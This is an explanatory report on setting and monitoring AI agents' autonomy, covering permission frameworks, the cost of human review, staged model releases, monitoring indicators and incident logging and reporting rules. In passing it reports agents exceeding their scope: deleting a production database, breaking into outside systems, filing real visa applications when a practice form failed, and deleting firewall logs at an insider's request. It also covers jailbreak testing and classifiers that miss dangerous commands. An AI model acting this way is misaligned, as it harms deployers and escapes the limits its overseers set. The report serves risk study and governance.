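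The bias is much stronger in comparisons between over-delegation and overhang. Someone may write about an agent that had too much permission and deleted a database, but nobody reports an incident when an agent with too little permission leaves work undone. Suppose 50 companies give their agents too much freedom, and five of them have a failure that reaches the press. Another 50 are too cautious, and each loses 500 hours of work that its agent could have done reliably. The repositories would gain five cases of over-delegation and none of overhang, even though the cautious companies lost 25,000 hours in total. The count wouldn't show which group lost more, because that depends on how bad the five failures were.

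Even when an overhang leads to harm, investigators will probably attribute the harm to something else. The harm comes only after a release, when the agent has the permission it lacked before. Investigators will find an agent with too much access and may never ask how long the ability had gone unused or why the limit on it disappeared. We would therefore expect a repository to contain no overhang incidents whether the danger is large or small.

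## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

A deployer can't decide where to set an agent's limits from incident records alone, because they leave out the work the agent could have done. *Separating Capability from Permission*, published in July 2026 by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, presents a method for setting those limits. It rates what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and, separately, what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5.

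### ExxonMobil's two scales

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the company allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as a label for an image | Run one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse them or another safeguard |
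| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions alone, within policies set beforehand |

The capability rating sets only the maximum autonomy level, so an agent rated C4 can receive A4 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at A4 is acceptable, using the questionnaire ExxonMobil already had for its other AI projects. If it isn't, they move down one level and ask again. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company redesigns the agent instead of deploying it.

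One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that includes readings from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to "find and fix" gaps, a supervising agent passes the work to three specialised agents. One locates the gap, another looks for the cause in the logs, and the third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents take a goal, plan the work and complete it.

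ExxonMobil runs this system at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data or lower the data's quality without anyone noticing, so a person approves consequential actions and monitors the results. The team also considered A2 workable, but justifies A3 by saying that people can check the output against a reliable source and reverse the repairs. These reasons conflict slightly, because people can't reverse a drop in quality they haven't noticed, so the case for A3 depends on how often someone checks the output against that source.

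A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It has a C3 rating but may only advise (A2). Its answers are hard to verify, and a company can't easily undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Holding the system at A2 gives an engineer the chance to reject bad advice, but some risk remains because the engineer may accept it.

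The two deployments show only that a large company can use the framework. Zheng and colleagues say they show it is effective, but report no error rates or comparison with other methods. The capability scale also describes the kind of work an agent can do, not how often it succeeds, so one C4 agent might finish 60% of its jobs and another 99%. A deployer still has to use the success rate from its own trial to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

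### When human review is worth its cost

The answer to that question often depends on whether someone reviews the agent's work. The earlier method for choosing a success rate assumed that a reviewer catches every fault. Without that assumption, a review is worth its cost when:

p × d × L > k

Here *p* is the chance that the agent fails, *d* is the share of failures the reviewer would catch, *L* is the loss from an uncaught failure and *k* is the cost of the review.

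Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks and each uncaught failure costs $5,000 (both figures are made up). Without checks, the expected loss is $100 a task. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of failures, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands, saves $13.60 a task. A check that catches 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did, saves $89. Catch rates may be quite different for other kinds of failure, such as a wrong figure in a report.

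In the first example of the coding agent, a developer spent 25 minutes approving 150 commands. At $60 an hour, the approvals cost $25, nearly twice the $13.60 they save. The developer would have to catch more than a quarter of the failures for the approvals to pay for themselves. Spending five minutes on the one command that could do real damage would cost $5 and be worth it even if the developer caught only 6% of failures.

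A second reviewer is worth much less than the first because it can catch only the failures that the first one missed. Anthropic's testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier let through, so adding the testers after the classifier would save about 57 cents a task in this example.

Limiting the loss from each failure may be cheaper than reviewing the work. If good backups cut the cost of a failure from $5,000 to $500, even a perfect reviewer saves only $10 a task. The company could then drop most reviews without taking on much more risk, provided somebody notices the failures in time to use the backups.

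### Losses that break the rule

The rule compares averages, so it works only for losses that a company can survive. Suppose a company has $5 million, and on each task its agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss by leaking customers' records. The expected loss is $10 a task. A check that catches 89% of such leaks saves an average of $8.90 a task, so under the rule the company would skip the check if it cost $10. Yet without the check, the company has nearly a 10% chance of going bankrupt over 100,000 tasks. It may reasonably pay more for the check than the check saves on average to reduce that risk, as people do when they buy insurance.

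A one-in-a-million risk is too small to measure in a trial, and some irreversible harms, such as a patient's death, have no sensible price. For harms like these, the deployer should first ask whether the agent needs the permission that makes them possible. If it does, a person should approve each use, regardless of the formula's result.

Correlated failures can concentrate losses in a single week. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a week and 2% fail independently, it loses about $100,000 in a typical week. But the average failure rate would also be 2% if nothing failed for 49 weeks and then a faulty update made every session fail in the 50th. The company would lose $5 million that week, and probably more, because its staff could not repair 1,000 failures at once. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many of a company's agents may share one underlying model, so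 a single weakness could affect them all.

Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated too. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands overall might catch every attempt to delete files and miss every attempt to send data to a certain kind of website. If the next dangerous command is of the second kind, the classifier would miss it despite its high overall catch rate.

But when failures are correlated, a few early reviews can be worth far more than the rule implies. If an update makes every session fail, a company that reviews the first 20 before starting the rest could prevent the other 980 failures and save $4.9 million. Even if each reviewer had only a 13.6% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one of the 20 would notice is about 95%, assuming they miss things independently.

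### Widening permission in steps

A company can get this benefit by widening an agent's permissions in steps, starting with actions that can be undone. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action, not on who approved it. A payment is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. They suggest having agents write drafts or pending records, which a person can correct before they become final.

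This is a possible plan for the coding agent, in a company that runs 350 coding sessions a week:

| Step | What the agent may do without asking | Sessions a week | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair failing tests on a copy of the code | 50 | 14 randomly chosen repairs, all correct |
| 2 | The same | 350 | 600 sessions at step 1 without a damaging failure |
| 3 | Also move programs to a new library, on a copy | 50 | 17 of 30 randomly chosen moves correct |
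| 4 | Send those moves straight to customers | 10 | 59 randomly chosen moves, all correct, and a rehearsed return to the old version |

The trials in steps 1, 3 and 4 show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds more often than the 80%, 40% and 95% assumed earlier for these jobs. A person still has to approve every run of the script that alters the live database, because that script isn't in the plan.

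The company should write down the evidence it needs before it sees any results. Otherwise it may keep testing until the agent passes by luck. An agent that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 59 tasks without a failure. If the company runs that trial ten times and accepts any pass, the chance rises to 39%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and specify which results would move the agent back a step.

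Limiting the number of sessions reduces the harm from failures but also slows learning. At 50 sessions a week, the 600 sessions needed for step 2 take 12 weeks. If none of them has a damaging failure, the company can be 95% confident that such failures affect fewer than one session in 200. A fault that affected one session in 200 would cause about three failures in those 12 weeks, compared with 21 if all 350 weekly sessions had changed at once. A company that can repair failures cheaply might prefer to start with more sessions and learn faster.

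The procedures for withdrawing a permission and recovering from damage need their own test. Summer Yue had a way to stop her email agent, but it didn't work from her phone. The test should include revoking the permission while the agent is running and restoring a damaged system from a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach. It should also check that staff can still do the work without the agent.

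### How Anthropic staged Mythos and Fable

AI developers can also widen access to a model in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

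Anthropic also said it would not release models this capable more widely until it had safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less risky model.

On 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 partners to the 50 or so that already had access, and each new partner had to meet its security requirements. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and these go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, although Anthropic admits that some harmless requests were also rerouted. Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to the restricted group.

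This followed much of the stepwise approach. Anthropic started with a small group, stated a condition in advance and limited what the public version could do. The delay also helped defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so many that checking and fixing them became the bottleneck.

However, the condition had no published threshold. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it judged its own safeguards robust enough for general release. It may have finished its tests that week, but outsiders had no standard to compare the results with. In more than 1,000 hours of outside testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards generally, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress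 towards one in a brief test. The last step, from about 200 organisations to the general public, was also by far the largest.

Three days after the release, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. The US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied by blocking everyone. Anthropic could reverse the release quickly, but its customers got no warning.

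Anthropic's steps controlled who could use the model and for which subjects, but not how much a customer's agent may do without asking. A company that gave Fable 5 the password to its customer database would have delegated too much even if all of Anthropic's safeguards worked.

### Whether people should have to approve every action

Official advice is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026 jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

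The agencies ask for human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, but not for every action. One passage goes further and lists "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps", which a strict reader could apply to almost everything an agent does.

Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action, and in February it said it was too early to mandate any particular form of oversight. It would rather ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Its evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. That evidence comes mainly from programming, where people can test the results before releasing them. Anthropic expects the shift from approving to interrupting to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work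 takes as much expertise as doing it.

The best argument for mandatory approval is that agents can act so fast that a person watching has almost no time to intervene. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. Approval is also easier to audit, because an inspector can check whether somebody approved a payment but would struggle to establish whether anyone had been "in a position" to stop it.

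However, a record of approval doesn't show that anyone thought about the decision. The testers caught few of the dangerous commands, and they caught fewer as the prompts accumulated. A rule that produces 150 approvals per job could leave a company with excellent records but very little protection. It would also take people's attention away from the few actions that matter.

The evidence supports requiring approval for a short list of irreversible or very costly actions, but not for everything. A short list won't guarantee careful review, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The way a request is presented probably matters too. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single commands, so reviewers may give more thought to a request that explains what will change and whether anyone can undo it.

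In practice the two sides are closer than their general statements suggest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But the two sides differ on who decides when a person must be asked. The agencies want designers or operators to decide, not the AI system, whereas in auto mode a classifier judges each risky command. The agencies also recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, so they do accept automated checks. They would presumably object if the classifier could waive an approval that the operator had required.

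They also differ on which work agents should do. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is a sensible start for a company that hasn't yet tested them. If the limit were permanent, the company couldn't use agents for more sensitive work even where they had proved reliable.

### Common errors

A common mistake is to grant permission because a model has a good reputation. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, note that the same model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them, so a test of the model alone can't justify either deployment. They propose recording whether each safeguard is sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. A company that has bought a monitoring tool but never tried it on the agent would have to record that safeguard as "not yet demonstrated". They illustrate the method with a fictional bank, and nobody has shown that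 it improves real decisions.

Companies also set a limit once and never revisit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company checked the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains enough access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

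Old limits can also be too tight. An approval rule written for a weak model may stay in force for years after a better model has made it unnecessary. The World Economic Forum recommends that each deployment's written authorisation include a renewal schedule. A new model, tool or data source should prompt an earlier review, because the evidence behind the old limit may no longer apply.

The third error is to treat an instruction in a prompt as a barrier. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write to files across a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. An instruction never to touch the logs might have stopped it, but removing its permission to write to them would have worked even if the agent misread that instruction or followed the employee's instead.

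Cuneo and colleagues therefore recommend that, where feasible, companies enforce important prohibitions in a way that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets them. Some product features fall between an instruction and a true barrier. For example, Claude Code's auto mode has "hard deny" rules for actions it should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets outside the company. A classifier still has to recognise the action and can make mistakes, whereas an agent with no access to the secrets can't send them.

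## Monitoring both gaps over time

A deployer has to keep measuring after granting permission, because vendors update their models and people change their settings and habits. It needs separate indicators for overhang and over-delegation, and it should decide in advance how to respond to a change in each.

### Signs of an overhang

| Indicator | What it shows | How it can mislead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
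| Longest job the agent does reliably in tests, against the longest it does unattended, both in human working time | Roughly how much autonomy is unused | Staff may have no longer jobs to give | Look for longer jobs and try them in a copy |
| Success without approvals in an isolated copy | Whether that kind of job needs approvals | The copy may be tidier than the live system | If success reaches the required rate, widen the permission by one step |
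| Share of sessions under auto-approval | How much autonomy people have already granted | Approval fatigue raises it as well as trust | Check the success rate in those sessions |
| Changes in permission settings | Where unused capability is coming into use | One broad rule can matter more than 100 narrow ones | Find the sessions each change affects and retest those jobs |
| Adoption of new harnesses | New routes to autonomy | Installations overstate use, and company logs miss tools on personal accounts | Test the harness before giving it credentials |

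Only the first two indicators measure the overhang. The others show people giving agents more autonomy, which may reduce the overhang or exceed what the agents can do reliably. If the share of sessions under auto-approval doubles, the company can't tell which has happened until it compares the success rate in those sessions with the rate the stakes require.

Trials in an isolated copy give the best evidence. An easy method is to rerun a random sample of last month's finished jobs there without approvals. Staff already know what a good result looks like, so they can score the reruns quickly. The sample should also include some longer jobs that people still do themselves, because otherwise it covers only work the agent has already been given.

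An agent can look more reliable than it is in a test copy where every tool works. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed responses, contradictory tool results and unavailable services. Their advice is for systems of several agents, but it applies equally well to one.

### Signs of over-delegation

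| Indicator | What it shows | How it can mislead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions per 1,000 sessions | How often the agent exceeds its instructions | It rises when someone searches harder, and falls when staff split jobs into shorter sessions | Remove the access the agent used |
| Blocked actions | How often the agent attempts something forbidden | Zero may mean that no control exists | Read a sample, then correct the instructions or the rule |
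| Reversals and repairs | How often people undo the agent's work | Nobody reverses an error that nobody has noticed | Restore approval for that kind of job |
| Time to detection | How long damage can grow | It leaves out errors that nobody has found yet | Check more often, or withdraw permissions whose effects soon become permanent |
| Share of planted prompts that reviewers catch | Whether reviewers read what they approve | Reviewers may learn to recognise the plants | Send fewer prompts, or add an automatic check |

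The share of sessions in which agents overstep is more informative than the number of companies where it has happened. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates for the security company Cequence. We can learn little from the 65% about how often agents overstep. If they did so in one session in 1,000, about 63% of companies would have a case within their first 1,000 sessions, and nearly all would have one within 5,000.

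The survey's findings about detection are more useful. Only 32% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. About 46% could not easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days, so they would struggle to calculate most of the indicators in the table. Respondents' confidence was also a poor guide to how tightly they limited access. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents the least access that the work required.

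Measured time to detection tends to be too short, especially for recent months. Suppose half of an agent's errors are found within a day and the other half after 70 days. At the end of the agent's first month, the dashboard will show only errors that were found within a day. The company should record each error under the month in which it happened and update that month's figures as more errors are found. It should also compare the time to detection with how long the damage can still be undone. If a mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a message deleted by mistake can't be recovered when the error takes 70 days to find.

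Planted prompts test the reviewers rather than the agent, by showing them requests that look dangerous but do nothing if approved. Anthropic tested its paid testers in a similar way, and a company can do the same with its own staff, who should know that it happens but not when. The plants should resemble mistakes the agent actually makes. Small samples give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 plants, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, so a drop from 75% to 70% the next month is little evidence that they have gotten worse.

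### How many clean sessions are enough

Serious harm may be so rare that a company sees none for months. A clean record still limits how common the harm can be. If harm occurs independently in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing with 95% confidence that harm affects fewer than one session in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without harm, or 30 weeks for a company that runs 1,000 a week. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, that company would expect about five harms a year.

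A single harm doesn't make the record useless, but the company then needs a longer one to show the same rate.

| Harms seen in *n* sessions | 95% upper bound on the rate | Sessions needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

The rule assumes that the company would notice every harm. If its checks find only a share *d* of harms, the bound after a clean record rises to roughly 3/(n × d). The company can estimate *d* by planting errors in finished work and counting how many its staff find. If they find 40%, then after 30,000 apparently clean sessions the company can conclude only that the harm rate is below about one in 4,000.

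Clean records can also mislead when someone selects them afterwards. Suppose 20 companies each run 30,000 sessions with an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm in each session. On average, one of the companies will see no harm. If the vendor presents that company as its reference customer, the agent will look safer than it is.

Most companies will never run enough sessions to measure very rare harms, so they should also count near-misses, which are events that could easily have caused harm but didn't. In the survey, 36% of respondents had caught one before it did material damage. Suppose near-misses normally occur in one session in 500 and harms in one in 10,000, and a change to the agent doubles both rates. Over the next 5,000 sessions, the company would expect 20 near-misses instead of 10, an increase it might well notice, but the expected number of harms would rise only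 from 0.5 to 1, which it couldn't distinguish from chance.

### After a model or harness update

An update weakens the earlier evidence because the 3/n rule assumes that the rate of harm is constant throughout the record. A new model may misjudge different cases from the old one. A new harness can matter just as much, even with the same model, as in the case of Summer Yue's lost emails.

Suppose a company has 30,000 clean sessions with an old model and 2,000 with its replacement. If it ignores the old sessions, the upper bound is one in 667. If it counts them in full, the bound is about one in 10,700, which is too optimistic unless the two models behave alike. As a compromise, it could count each old session as a tenth of a new one, which gives a bound of about one in 1,700. The fraction is a judgement, and the company might choose a larger one after a small change to the harness and zero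 after a change of vendor.

Frequent updates therefore limit what a company can learn about each version of an agent. If the company runs 1,000 sessions a week and the vendor updates the agent every month, each version accumulates about 4,300 sessions. Even with a perfect record, the company can't show that a version's failure rate is below about one in 1,400.

The company can partly make up for this by comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of test jobs. It can also keep using an old version for its riskiest work, if the vendor allows it, and give the new version only a small share of sessions at first. Limits set outside the model are the least likely to change when the model is updated. If the agent's account has no password for the customer database, a model update won't give it one.

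### Who can see what

No single organisation has all the data for these indicators. Developers see traffic from thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Suppose an agent reads a list of customers, compresses the file and emails it to an outside address. Each request may look ordinary to the developer, and the problem is obvious only to someone who can see all three in order.

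Deployers can see the order of events and the outcome, but only within their own systems. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact, the organisations' logs aren't automatically linked. Even within one company, logs can be incomplete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that uses a web browser. Its log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data-collection policy in an earlier session.

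A deployer may also have too few sessions to recognise a fault that the developer could find. A company with 2,000 sessions will probably not see a fault that affects one in 10,000, but 500 such companies would see about 100 cases between them. Reports of odd outcomes from many deployers can therefore help the developer find faults that neither side would find alone.

The public usually learns only what a company or a victim discloses, and often learns it late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

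### What the rules require companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and let providers monitor a system after its sale and deployers monitor its operation. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, but the Act doesn't specify a format or fields.

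These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). Many coding and refund agents will probably never count as high-risk. Two technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but neither was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them. The draft European standard covers the events that deployers need to monitor, according to the German engineering association VDE.

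Pustozerova and colleagues propose much fuller records, based on input from 23 experts. These records would include the agent's messages and reasoning, changes to its memory, the tools it could use, the tools it used, and the identity behind each tool call. They would also include the autonomy its designers intended and the autonomy it had during the incident. This would help a company distinguish authorised autonomy, effective permission and exercised autonomy, although the proposal mainly concerns attacks on agents.

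They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because a slow attack can go unnoticed for longer. So can an accident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its security incidents, and by then logs kept for only six months could have been deleted. But long, detailed logs contain personal data and trade secrets, and an agent or attacker might tamper with them. A deployer could keep full logs for the permissions that can do the most damage and shorter logs for the rest, and store both where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

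### What the rules require companies to report

The United States has no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour publicly (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some states have rules for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will set a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027.

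Few agent failures are likely to qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define the term using the same four categories. Three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Regulators may need a report to find out whether an incident meets those conditions. Even required reports need to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

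The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how narrow the state definition is. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said it did not meet the threshold. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the AI Act required a report.

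Federal guidance from October 2026 has a much wider definition but is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers what the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Actions caused mainly by instructions an attacker planted don't count. The guidance also defines near-misses.

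*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that fits this definition. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department site. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Hoefer reports that the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root cause analysis and stronger controls before an agent resumes work.

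A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it assigned an official to design the process. The final August draft of the administration's AI framework had no process for public reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A House bill from June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

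GovAI, a think tank, proposes requiring developers to report near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early. Hoefer explains that protection may matter because a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew is also useful to someone suing the company. Aviation offers a partial precedent. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU aviation rules combine mandatory reporting with removing identifying details and not punishing the people who report.

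Nearly all these rules and proposals concern developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that openly available models and agents also need independent incident reporting. It cites a demonstration in which local AI models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. An ordinary company that uses agents has few AI-specific reporting duties, though privacy or industry rules may apply. It can still use the federal definitions in its own incident register, which would make its near-misses easier to compare with other companies'.

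### One month at one company

The figures below are invented. The company's coding agent works on copies of the company's programs and asks permission before running most commands. A second agent pays customer refunds of up to $500 on its own. During the month, 600 larger refunds went to human reviewers.

| Indicator | Coding | Refunds up to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Success rate the stakes require | 80% | 98% |
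| Correct without approval, in a random sample | 57 of 60 | 288 of 300 |
| Longest job tested at the required rate | 2 hours | Every job is short |
| Longest job left unattended | 15 minutes | Every job is short |
| Sessions without approvals | 12% | 100% |
| Changes in settings | 9 rules approving test commands | Limit raised from $200 to $500 |
| New harnesses | 3 developers trying one | None |
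| Out-of-scope actions per 1,000 sessions | 0.5 | 3 |
| Blocked actions | 31 | 0 |
| Reversals and repairs per 1,000 sessions | 20 | 15 |
| Median time to detection | Same day | 19 days |
| Planted prompts that reviewers caught | 12 of 40 | 34 of 40, among the larger refunds |

Together the two agents took two out-of-scope actions per 1,000 sessions, but neither problem is visible in that combined rate. If a manager responded to it by requiring more approvals everywhere, the coding overhang would grow.

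The coding sample shows with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds on more than 87% of these jobs, above the required 80%. Developers caught only 30% of the planted prompts, so the approvals take time and provide little protection. The company should stop asking for approval of this work on copies, starting with 50 sessions a week, as in the earlier stepwise plan.

None of the 4,000 coding sessions did serious damage, which gives an upper bound of one in 1,333 on the rate of serious damage. But the vendor updated the harness during the month, and only 1,500 sessions came afterwards, so the bound for the current version is one in 500. That is good enough for work where a failure wastes an afternoon, but not for changes to the live database, which still need approval. The planted prompts suggest that the developers may not read approval requests carefully, so the company should present requests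 for database changes separately and explain what will change. It should also test the new harness before more developers adopt it.

The refund agent's 96% is below the required 98%, although it is slightly higher than the coding agent's 95%. The requirement is 98% because a review costs $2 and a wrong refund costs the company $127 on average. Scaling up the 12 errors in the sample gives an estimate of about 240 for the whole month, with a plausible range of 125 to 410. Staff reversed only 90 refunds, so most of the errors probably went unnoticed. The lack of blocked actions isn't reassuring either, because the payment tool has no rule that could block anything.

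The company should lower the agent's limit to $100, because reviewing smaller refunds costs more than it saves. In the sample, 4 of the 60 refunds above $100 were wrong, at an average cost of $300, and so were 8 of the 240 smaller ones, at an average cost of $40. If reviewers catch 85% of errors, a $2 review saves an average of about $17 on a larger refund but only $1.13 on a smaller one. The company should also change the payment tool so that it can refund only the order under discussion, and never more than the customer paid. It should recheck the refunds made since it raised the limit, because many of the errors may not have surfaced yet.

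The lower limit sends about 1,200 more refunds a month to the reviewers, which triples their workload. They may then read less carefully, so the company should keep planting prompts. On these figures, reviewing refunds between $100 and $500 saves more than it costs as long as the reviewers catch more than 10% of the errors.
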